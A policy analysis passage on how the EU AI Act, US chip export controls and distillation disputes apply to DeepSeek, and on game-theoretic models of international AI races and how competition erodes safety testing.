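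None of these measures affects someone who downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on a computer in Milan or Seoul. A local copy doesn't have to send anything to China, but it also lacks the Italian warnings, which are part of the app and website.

### How the EU AI Act applies to a developer in China

The EU's AI Act regulates models as well as the apps built on them. It applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. "Placing on the market" means first making the model available there in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free. DeepSeek can therefore fall under the law by offering a model on a download page, even if it has no European office or paying customers.

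A provider outside the EU must normally appoint an authorised representative inside it. The representative keeps the model's technical documents for the authorities, answers their questions, and must resign and inform them if it believes the provider is breaking the rules. This gives a regulator in Brussels a way to communicate with a laboratory in Hangzhou, but does not give the regulator power over the laboratory's money or staff.

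Developers of open-source models, who publish the weights under a free licence, are exempt from appointing a representative and preparing most of the documents. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks from the most capable models that could affect the whole EU market. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft (Arab 48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

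The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Engineers often estimate the number with the formula

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each piece of text and D is the number of pieces, called tokens, in its training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, the model on which it built R1. The result is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. V3 was therefore probably exempt from the stricter duties, although R1-0528, a later version of R1, did badly in CAISI's jailbreak test. The threshold measures the scale of training and takes no account of safeguards.

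V4 is larger and may be closer to the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or reach justify it. In either case, officials depend on the developer for facts about the model's training. A provider must notify the Commission when its model crosses the threshold, but if it doesn't, outsiders can only estimate whether the model has crossed it.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market were given two more years to comply. The delay applies to R1 but not to V4. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, require corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). Fines for failures such as inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission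 can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, and it is building its own test facilities, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so the AI Office can download and test a model without the company's help. If the office finds a serious danger, it can order DeepSeek to stop offering the model in Europe, but it cannot retrieve copies that have already been downloaded.

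The AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, some of them about safety and security. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training content nor joined informal talks with the office. Arab 48 reports that the recipients included Chinese companies, but the Commission did not name them. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identifies only OpenAI and Anthropic.

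DeepSeek may therefore have received a request, but nobody has confirmed this. The company does not appear to have announced that it has appointed a European representative, published a summary of V4's training content or signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice. Its compliance with the Act remains unknown, and the Commission has not announced any penalty against it.

Regulators can also apply the Act without dealing with DeepSeek. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from the places where people may use its model, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the model's provider. A German software company could thus inherit DeepSeek's duties. That company would have an address, assets and customers in the EU, but it may be unable to answer questions about how DeepSeek trained the model.

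### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The United States can also act before a model exists, by restricting the chips that a laboratory uses to train it. The Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The stated concern was military use, and officials later said they also wanted to slow China's progress in AI.

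The first rule limited both how fast a chip could calculate and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated about as fast as its best chip but exchanged data more slowly. BIS took a year to bar it. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, according to its technical report of December 2024, and wrote its software to work around the slower connections. The control affected DeepSeek's engineering, but V3 still came close to the American frontier.

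In December 2024 BIS turned to China's ability to make its own chips. It restricted 24 types of manufacturing equipment, three software tools and the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and blacklisted about 140 organisations (Capacity Media's *US tightens chip export controls to China hitting manufacturing equipment*). In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing requirements to much of the world but exempted certain allies and small orders. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" (Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence*, 2025). Four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce it.

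Since 2022, Chinese companies have also used barred chips without importing them, by renting computing power over the internet from data centres in South-East Asia. According to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that such rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Smuggling is a separate problem, and American officials have investigated Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, on suspicion that it diverted Nvidia chips to China.

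BIS addressed rentals on 16 November 2026, four years after the first controls, with a rule described in The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that gives a company with headquarters or a parent in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The same limit applies to companies from other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if a data centre later starts renting out access above the limit to any of these companies. Centres already providing such access have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence.

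The unit combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives 15,832 units. The limit therefore equals about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750, citing TechCrunch.

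A company could still train a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 without crossing the limit, although more slowly and without the experiments that come before a final run. V3's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have about the same rating as H100s. At full use, 750 such chips could finish the run in roughly 3,700 hours, or five months, compared with less than two months on DeepSeek's own 2,048. Newer models need more computing power, so the limit constrains them more. BIS also counts linked data centres together to stop a customer from splitting one large job among several small centres.

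The rule restricts chip sales and also generates information about them. BIS expects chip sellers to keep records of how foreign data centres check who owns their customers, and to stop a sale if a centre can't provide this information. Sellers also need licences to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies are exempt from the licence requirement if they report each month on the chips, their quantity and where they went.

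The rule may be enforced less strictly than it is written. The Commerce Department must enforce it, but had resisted it before the Treasury and the National Security Council directed its writing, according to CNN's account in ANI's *New US Rules Restrict AI Chip Exports To China And Embargoed Nations*. In STAMP terms, the controller with the power to act may not fully share the goal. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations nevertheless called the rule the "first good-faith effort" in a year and a half to close the gaps.

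Some evidence suggests but does not prove that the controls have slowed DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips troubled the company more than money did, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the success of an American policy. CAISI's estimate of V4's lag behind the American frontier is also consistent with a shortage of chips. But smaller budgets, less experience or the choice of tests could also explain the gap, and nobody can observe how DeepSeek would have done without the controls.

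Some evidence also suggests that Chinese developers are getting around the chip export controls. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on X that DeepSeek and three other Chinese developers built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. No official finding has confirmed this. If he is right, the controls did not keep the best chips from DeepSeek, though they may still have raised the price and limited how many it could get.

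The controls also encourage China to replace American chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's H200 was the best chip China could buy under licence, but that Chinese companies had ordered few because they were developing their own (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He thought the Chinese chips were "probably many years behind". If they catch up, the United States will lose much of its ability to influence Chinese AI training through chip controls.

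### Distillation and access to American models

Chinese laboratories can also obtain help from American models through distillation. A developer sends a large number of questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to produce similar answers. In the simplest version, the student's training minimises

L = −Σ log p(y | x)

where x is a question, y is the teacher's answer, and p is the probability that the student gives that answer. The loss L falls as the student becomes more likely to answer as the teacher did. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights, only its answers.

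National models usually show foreign AI releases affecting the country that receives them, but with distillation, a domestic product helps shape the foreign one. American companies can limit this by closing accounts, checking customers' identities or hiding a model's reasoning. The US government has less direct control because the companies hold the accounts and the logs.

OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. In a February 2026 memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing to extract the abilities of American models and said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had tried to get around access restrictions.

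Anthropic published more detail that month in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek based on internet addresses, account data and coordinated patterns of use. Anthropic said DeepSeek used some of its prompts to have Claude grade answers, and a developer can use such grades to train a model by trial and error.

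DeepSeek's share was only about 1% of the total, but a small set of good answers can be valuable late in training. DeepSeek's R1 paper describes using about 800,000 examples to pass reasoning skills to smaller models. But 150,000 exchanges could not replace the trillions of tokens in a model's basic training. The exchanges might explain some of V4's abilities, but their number alone is not enough to tell how much Claude contributed, or even whether DeepSeek used the answers in V4.

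The White House took up the accusation in April 2026. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memo that foreign groups, mainly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale. Chinese officials rejected the charge as baseless.

DeepSeek had given a narrower answer in its R1 paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025. It said its base model's training data came from the web, where some pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it had not included those answers deliberately. This is a plausible answer to the early accusations, since AI-written text is common online, but it does not address Anthropic's later claim about fraudulent accounts.

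Outsiders cannot determine whether the accusations against DeepSeek are true because the strongest evidence is in private logs. The accusers also compete with DeepSeek and would benefit from restrictions on it. Anthropic's account is specific enough for an independent auditor with access to the logs to check, but readers without that access have to trust Anthropic's attribution.

Stopping distillation would be difficult even if every accusation were true. Chinese resellers who offer cheap access to Claude can mix a laboratory's questions with those of ordinary customers. Stricter identity checks would catch some resellers but would also inconvenience legitimate users. A company could make its model's answers less useful for training by hiding the reasoning behind them, but customers often want to see that reasoning.

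### Slower training and safer training

Chip controls and account bans can reduce a foreign laboratory's computing power or its access to answers from American models, but they do not require it to test its next model for dangerous abilities or to build better safeguards. They can delay a model's release without making the model any harder to jailbreak.

A chip shortage could even make a laboratory's models less safe, because safety tests need computing power that the laboratory may prefer to use for training. This concern is reasonable, but no published evidence shows that DeepSeek has cut its testing for this reason. The weak results in CAISI's security tests have other possible causes, such as less interest in safeguards or less experience with them.

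One reply is that delay gives other people time to prepare, which reduces the damage even if the model itself is no safer. Suppose 100 power companies have a weakness that a capable open-weight model would help attackers exploit, and five of them fix it each month. If the model is released after eight months, 60 companies are still exposed. If chip controls delay it by another four months, 40 are.

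The benefit depends on what is repaired at home during those four months. If nothing is, all 100 companies remain exposed and the controls only postpone the attacks. Slowing DeepSeek also protects nobody if another developer has already released an equally capable model that the attackers would use instead. Chip controls therefore work best as a safety measure when combined with domestic defences, which the export rules do not provide for.

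Another reply is that control over chips gives Washington something to trade. It could offer a Chinese laboratory more computing power in return for safety tests, better safeguards or a delay in releasing model weights. A permanent ban removes this incentive, because the laboratory would get no chips whether or not it tested its models.

So far, BIS has not published a rule that makes access to chips depend on how a Chinese developer tests its models. When it reviews licences for exports to the five higher-risk countries, it considers national security, foreign policy and how well the country enforces export rules. China has treated the controls as part of a wider trade dispute. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November 2026 rule, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Beijing can also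 restrict minerals that American industry needs.

A trade of chips for safety would also need verification. The United States can count the chips it licenses, but it would have to know whether the laboratory had run the promised tests, reported the results honestly and taken the same care with undisclosed models. These are facts about training, which foreign governments know least about, so Washington would probably need help from the Chinese government or from inspectors whom both sides accept.

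Bessent offered a different justification in November 2026, saying that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On this view, the controls are useful even if DeepSeek never becomes safer, because they help American companies stay ahead. Whether that lead protects the public depends partly on how careful those companies are in keeping it.

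## The foreign developer as a competitor: how race pressure works

If an American company shortens its safety tests because of DeepSeek's progress, or Congress abandons a safety law for the same reason, the extra risk comes from American models. In that case, DeepSeek acts as a competitor rather than a disturbance.

A disturbance acts on outcomes. In the model x = f(u, d), it changes domestic risk, x, through the supply of foreign models, d. A competitor acts on the controllers, who choose u. If u covers the safety effort of domestic companies as well as government policy, and p is how close the rival appears to be, then

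x = f(u(p), d)

A rise in p can weaken u and raise risk while d stays the same. Race pressure mainly affects the goal, one of the four conditions for control. A regulator may keep its legal powers and its reports from developers while its officials start to worry that enforcement will help a rival.

Because p measures appearances, a false belief about a rival can have the same effect as a true one. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the example of the 1950s missile race. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union might have hundreds by 1959. The United States hurried to close a gap that did not exist. When it learned of its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

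Companies also face pressure from domestic rivals, but a national safety law slows all domestic rivals together. A foreign rival can escape the law, so officials who worry about a foreign laboratory may reject a law they would accept if every competitor were domestic.

### Drift towards the limits of safe operation

Companies usually give up on safety gradually rather than in a single decision. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), Jens Rasmussen, who studied accidents in industry and transport, attributes this drift to ordinary attempts to save money and effort.

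In his account, people can do a job in many ways, within three limits. Beyond one limit the company fails financially, beyond another the workload is unacceptable, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe. Managers demand efficiency to avoid the first limit, and staff look for easier methods to avoid the second. Both efforts push the work towards the third. A safety campaign counters this pressure only while it lasts.

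People may not notice the drift, because a dangerous system usually has several layers of protection and nothing happens when one of them weakens. Suppose four teams check a system independently, and each misses one dangerous fault in ten. One fault in 10,000 gets past all four. If every team becomes a little hastier and misses two in ten, 16 in 10,000 get past. The risk is 16 times as high, but each team has seen only its own small change. These numbers are invented and optimistic, because a deadline that rushes all four teams at once makes their mistakes less independent.

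Rasmussen found this pattern in the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in 1987. Separate departments had allowed too many passengers, accepted overloaded trucks, moved the ship to a different port and put the crew under time pressure. Each was trying to keep its own costs down, and none could see how the decisions combined.

His diagram of a regulated industry shows outside pressure at every level, from the political climate at the top to the pace of technology at the bottom. A foreign AI rival could add to the pressure at each one. The entries below are an interpretation, since Rasmussen did not write about AI:

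| Level | Pressure from a foreign rival | Possible drift |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Fear that a safety law will cost the country its lead | Later or weaker duties |
| Regulator | Blame for slowing domestic companies | Longer deadlines, milder enforcement |
| Company leadership | Customers, investors and staff who prefer whoever is ahead | Earlier releases |
| Research and safety teams | Less time and computing power before a release | Fewer tests, more exceptions |

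The upper levels, which are supposed to resist pressure on the lower ones, may be under pressure themselves. Rasmussen writes that competition in the weak shipping market of the 1980s neutralised both the insurers and the national authorities that oversaw shipowners. He also cites six to ten years as the time American regulators need to write detailed safety rules.

Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would solve the problem, because people tend to use them up. He preferred to make the limit visible. An AI company could do this by announcing in advance which test results would stop a release, so that staff could see when meeting a deadline would mean crossing the limit. This is harder for AI than for ships, because nobody knows exactly where the limit is for a new model. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift in a computer simulation. This shows that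 the account is coherent, but it does not measure how strong the drift is in any AI laboratory.

### A race between two teams

Rasmussen explains how pressure spreads through an organisation but not how much safety a company gives up. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, calculate this for teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model has four parts:

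- **Capability (c):** each team's skill, which lies somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than risk-taking.
- **Safety (s):** each team's level of precaution, between 0 and 1. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its AI works as intended with a probability of 70% and causes a disaster with a probability of 30%.
- **Winner takes all:** a team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and only its safety matters.
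- **Enmity (e):** how much a team minds losing, between 0 and 1. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − D. The follower expects a payoff of (1 − e)s if it stays behind and just under s − D if it overtakes. It stays behind as long as

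(1 − e)s ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e

The leader can therefore afford a safety level of

s = min(1, D/e)

This matches the result in the paper. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1, meaning the follower considers losing as bad as a disaster, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2 without giving the follower a reason to overtake, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.4, the leader can maintain 0.5. The follower's expected payoff is then 0.3 whether it stays behind (0.6 × 0.5) or overtakes (0.5 − 0.2), so it gains nothing by cutting its own safety further. The numbers in all the race examples here are illustrative.

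The formula can support two different policies, because doubling the lead (D) has the same effect as halving the enmity (e). An official can use it to argue for chip controls, which are meant to widen the lead, or for diplomacy, which is meant to reduce enmity. The two policies can also interfere with each other. If chip controls widened the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the safety level the leader can maintain would fall from 0.5 to about 0.38.

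Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity toward its rivals, but their derivation uses only the follower's. The leader is safe from being overtaken if the follower finds losing acceptable. If the leader is American and the follower Chinese, what China expects to happen if America wins matters more in this model than how Americans feel about China.

Enmity also includes more than hostility. Because the model sets a safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, it implies that

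e = (value of winning − value of losing) / (value of winning − value of disaster)

If a team values winning at 10, losing at 0 and a disaster at −10, then e is 0.5. If it later values a disaster at −90, e falls to 0.1, even though it likes its rival no better. With a lead of 0.2, that change would let the leader raise its safety level from 0.4 to 1.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each pause or race towards superintelligence, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states consider a catastrophe bad enough, pausing is in each one's own interest. If they consider it less bad, each would pause only if it trusted the other to do so. If the leading state fears a catastrophe and pauses, but the other sees a chance to overtake, the other races. The paper is a preprint, and its thresholds depend on how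 national leaders weigh a catastrophe, which nobody can measure well.

A leader can also lower e by making second place more attractive. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact doesn't need a court to enforce it because both sides gain by keeping to it.

### A safety law in one country

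Opponents of a strict domestic safety law often argue that it would hand the lead to a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* does not examine such a law, but its assumptions make the calculation possible. Suppose the leader's country sets a minimum safety level, the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.4:

| Minimum safety for the leader | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or up to 0.5 | Leader | 0.5 | 50% |
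| 0.6 | Follower | About 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.7 | Follower | About 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | Follower | About 0.8 | 20% |

Opponents are right that a demanding law makes the leader lose the race. A moderately demanding law also makes disaster more likely, because the follower must take more risk to win. But the strictest law makes disaster least likely, because the follower can overtake the leader while remaining fairly careful.

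The leader's country would still slightly prefer to race. It expects a payoff of 0.5 from winning with a safety level of 0.5, and about 0.48 from watching a fairly careful rival win. At higher enmity it would lose much more by stepping back. The calculation also depends on the follower cutting safety no more than it needs to, which a government would hesitate to rely on.

### The feedback loop

The formula gives the end point of a race. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach it through a "ratchet", in which each team slightly reduces its precautions in response to the others. The effect of this feedback loop depends on how strongly each team responds.

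Suppose an American laboratory cuts its safety effort by 1 unit. A Chinese laboratory responds to every American cut with one 0.8 times as large, and the American laboratory responds to every Chinese cut with one 0.9 times as large. The Chinese laboratory first cuts 0.8 units, the American laboratory then cuts another 0.72, and so on. In total, the American laboratory cuts

1 + 0.72 + 0.72² + … = 1/(1 − 0.72) ≈ 3.6 units

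The first cut has grown to about 3.6 times its original size, and the Chinese laboratory has cut about 2.9 units. If the product of the two response rates is 1 or more, the cuts do not get smaller, and they continue until a laboratory has nothing left to cut or someone changes how they respond.

The strength of the feedback loop depends on the product of the two response rates, so one country can weaken it without the other's agreement. If the American laboratory responded at a rate of 0.2 instead of 0.9, perhaps because the law fixed most of its tests, the first cut would grow by only about a fifth. The same loop could improve safety if each side responded to the other's extra precautions by adding some of its own.

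A national model can include the effect of DeepSeek's progress on American companies, but the other half of this loop, the effect of American cuts on DeepSeek, falls outside it. An analyst who takes the rival's behaviour as given would count the first American cut of 1 unit and miss the other 2.6. Modelling a foreign developer as a competitor therefore shows the pressure on domestic controllers, but not how much of that pressure their own country has caused.

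No one has measured these response rates for AI laboratories. The closest evidence is an experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). Pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half steps, but unsafe choices raised the player's chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

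Participants chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, as the feedback loop requires, and when they were behind. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and neither did participants' general attitude to risk. However, the researchers had planned to test the effects of risk and risk attitudes, and looked for the effects of the opponent's behaviour only after those tests found no significant effect. Also, the setbacks in the experiment harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

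### Whether information about a rival raises the risk

A government that fears a race may want to know exactly how advanced its rival is. *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that it may be safer not to know. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters a lot, enmity is high (µ = 2, e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
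| Skill matters little, enmity is lower (µ = 0.5, e = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, so if the winner was reckless, both teams were usually weak. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams will also cut corners if they are close in capability. Even so, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in the second row.

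Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model. In Armstrong's version the higher score always wins, but here the first team's chance of winning is

σ(m(k₁ − k₂))

where k is capability minus safety, and σ is the same curve that CAISI uses to turn differences in ability into probabilities. The number m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1 and an 88% chance if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model produces the same leader's safety level as Armstrong's, min(1, D/e).

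Decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety greatly improves the odds of winning. The effect of information also depends on m. States may compete less if they learn they are far apart, but may abandon precautions if they learn they are close. In the paper's main simulation, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and riskier when m is above 6.

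The paper illustrates both effects with two historical cases. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed that the space race was close, and the United States sped up its own satellite programme. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race with its neighbours. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they do not test it.

The result suggests that a published estimate of DeepSeek's lag could calm officials who expect a long contest with many winners, but alarm those who believe a few months will decide the outcome.

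Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a clearer benefit from openness. In their model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high enough, each has reason to advance only as fast as safety research, as long as the other does the same. This restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built until they release it, because one could gain a large lead before its rival reacted. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

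The models reach different conclusions partly because they deal with different choices. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose their safety level once, using what they know about a rival to decide how far to cut it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can change course at any time, and they use what they know about a rival to judge whether it is still holding back. Publishing a laboratory's test scores mostly informs rivals' decisions about how far to cut safety. Evidence about its training plans and safety tests would be more useful for judging whether it is still holding back.

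### When a lead makes the follower reckless

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that a wider lead can reduce safety, which never happens in Armstrong's formula. In the paper's model, two states gradually learn how to use a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy its newest version, which is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster.

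A follower that is far behind gives up. One that has caught up can often be careful, because it can win with a version of its system that it understands. A follower that is somewhat behind but still capable may gamble on its newest version if it greatly fears losing, and the overall risk can then be higher than in a close race. Stafford and colleagues compare this follower to a runner who is too far behind to win honestly but close enough to win by taking a shortcut.

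DeepSeek could fit this description. If chip controls left it a few months behind and increased Chinese fear of American dominance, they might make it the dangerous follower described in the model. If they left it years behind, the risk might fall. The paper nevertheless cautions against using its results to decide whether to widen or narrow a gap, and suggests that building trust or discouraging both sides from deploying the technology may work better. In its model, lower enmity never increases the risk, but a change in the lead can raise or lower it.

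They also find that safety research can backfire. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their newest version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%, but both can hold back if the chance is above about 20%. Research that reduced the chance from 21% to 16% would make each deployment safer but could make a disaster more likely overall, because the states would start taking a risk they had avoided. Larger improvements still reduce the total risk.

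### One winner, costly safety and united governments

The basic race model assumes that the first team to finish wins everything. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives several reasons why this may be wrong for AI. Rivals can copy or steal a capability, discover it independently, or reach it soon after the leader. DeepSeek makes its models easy to copy by publishing their weights. If second place is still worth having, enmity is low and developers have less reason to cut corners on safety.

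It can also be dangerous for several developers to finish, because each may cause a disaster. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, both sides become less careful when the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, because each gets less of the benefit of its own effort. With enmity at 0.9 and no information about capabilities, their formula gives a safety level 45% lower than when only the winner's precautions count, unless safety is already at its maximum.

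The belief that only one competitor can win could drive a race even if it is false. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that fear of a rival gaining a decisive advantage could lead otherwise responsible people to cut corners. Officials might even accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of an AI system if they considered falling behind unacceptable.

The models also assume that safety work slows developers down. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) states this condition explicitly, arguing that competition drives safety work down to a bare minimum if that work slows the growth of capability. Some safety work does not have this effect. A company that wants businesses to trust its AI agents has a commercial reason to stop attackers from hijacking them, and protecting a model from theft helps to preserve a lead. Tests for dangerous capabilities,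 however, can delay a release, and customers may never notice them. Race pressure is therefore likely to do the most damage to precautions that mainly protect people who are not customers.

Most models of international races treat each country as a single player. The Commerce Department's resistance to the 2026 chip rule shows that officials within one government can disagree about how to compete. Laboratories also make their own decisions. DeepSeek, for example, decides how thoroughly to test a model, and may choose differently from the Chinese government. Divisions within a country can add to the pressure. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more developers shifts its resources towards speed.

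In Armstrong's model with several teams and known capabilities, D is the leader's margin over the second-best team, wherever that team is based. Suppose an American company leads another American company by 0.1 and DeepSeek by 0.3, and enmity is 1 throughout. The leader can stay ahead with a safety level of at most 0.1, and slowing DeepSeek would not raise that limit. If the second American company cared much less about losing, with an enmity of 0.2, competition from it would allow a safety level of 0.5, but competition from DeepSeek would allow only 0.3, so DeepSeek would set the limit. An analyst therefore has to ask which rival an American company feared before attributing a cut in its safety tests to foreign competition.

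## Race pressure in practice after DeepSeek

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many American officials and executives argued that safety rules would help China win the AI race. Their argument is weak evidence of race pressure, because anyone who already opposed a rule had a reason to cite a new rival. A weakened rule is better evidence, but the rule's opponents might have succeeded without DeepSeek. The most convincing evidence would be an official or company that supported a rule before the release and stopped supporting it afterwards because of DeepSeek.

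### The reaction to R1

On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, and President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. Two days later, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut off trade and investment in AI between the United States and China, but Congress did not pass it. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

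David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, used R1 to defend a decision Trump had already made. He wrote that R1 proved Trump right to revoke President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, because China would not have restrained its own companies in the same way. The order had required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the federal government, so officials lost some of their feedback when Trump revoked it. He did so on 20 January, the day R1 came out and a week before the panic, and his party had promised the revocation in its July 2024 election platform.

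Technology executives had also been warning of a race for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought the day after Trump's inauguration to tell him that America must win the "AI War". In an earlier essay opposing AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI.

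People who wanted tighter controls also used R1 to support positions they already held. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for stronger chip controls a few weeks before. He wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that many claims about DeepSeek's threat to American leadership were "greatly overstated", but that its releases made chip controls even more important. He later told ChinaTalk that people new to the subject had mistaken R1's low cost for a sudden change, when costs had been falling for years. If he was right, officials were reacting partly to a false impression of how close DeepSeek was to American developers.

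### OpenAI's submission to the White House

In early 2025 the White House asked for proposals for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI responded on 13 March with a submission by its head of global affairs (Lehane, 2025), warning that America's lead in AI was narrowing. It called DeepSeek's R1 noteworthy as a "gauge of the state of this competition" rather than for its abilities, which it considered at best level with those of several American models.

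Lehane counted 781 AI bills introduced in American states that year. He argued that these bills would benefit China, because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. He proposed letting companies volunteer to work with the federal government on testing in exchange for protection from state laws on frontier model security. In an interview quoted in Insurance Journal (2025), he suggested the US AI Safety Institute, which Commerce later renamed CAISI, as the main point of contact.

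Pre-emption means replacing state laws with federal ones, or with no law at all. Under OpenAI's proposal, federal testers might have learned more about new models than any state could, by using classified intelligence. But companies could have refused to take part, and states would have lost some of their power over those that joined. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state law.

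The submission also warned that using DeepSeek's models in critical infrastructure was risky because the Chinese government could compel the company to manipulate them. Lehane suggested that security rules for data centres in allied countries could ban Chinese equipment, as well as any models that violated privacy or created security risks. Unlike the argument about state laws, which treats DeepSeek as a competitor, these proposals are about security.

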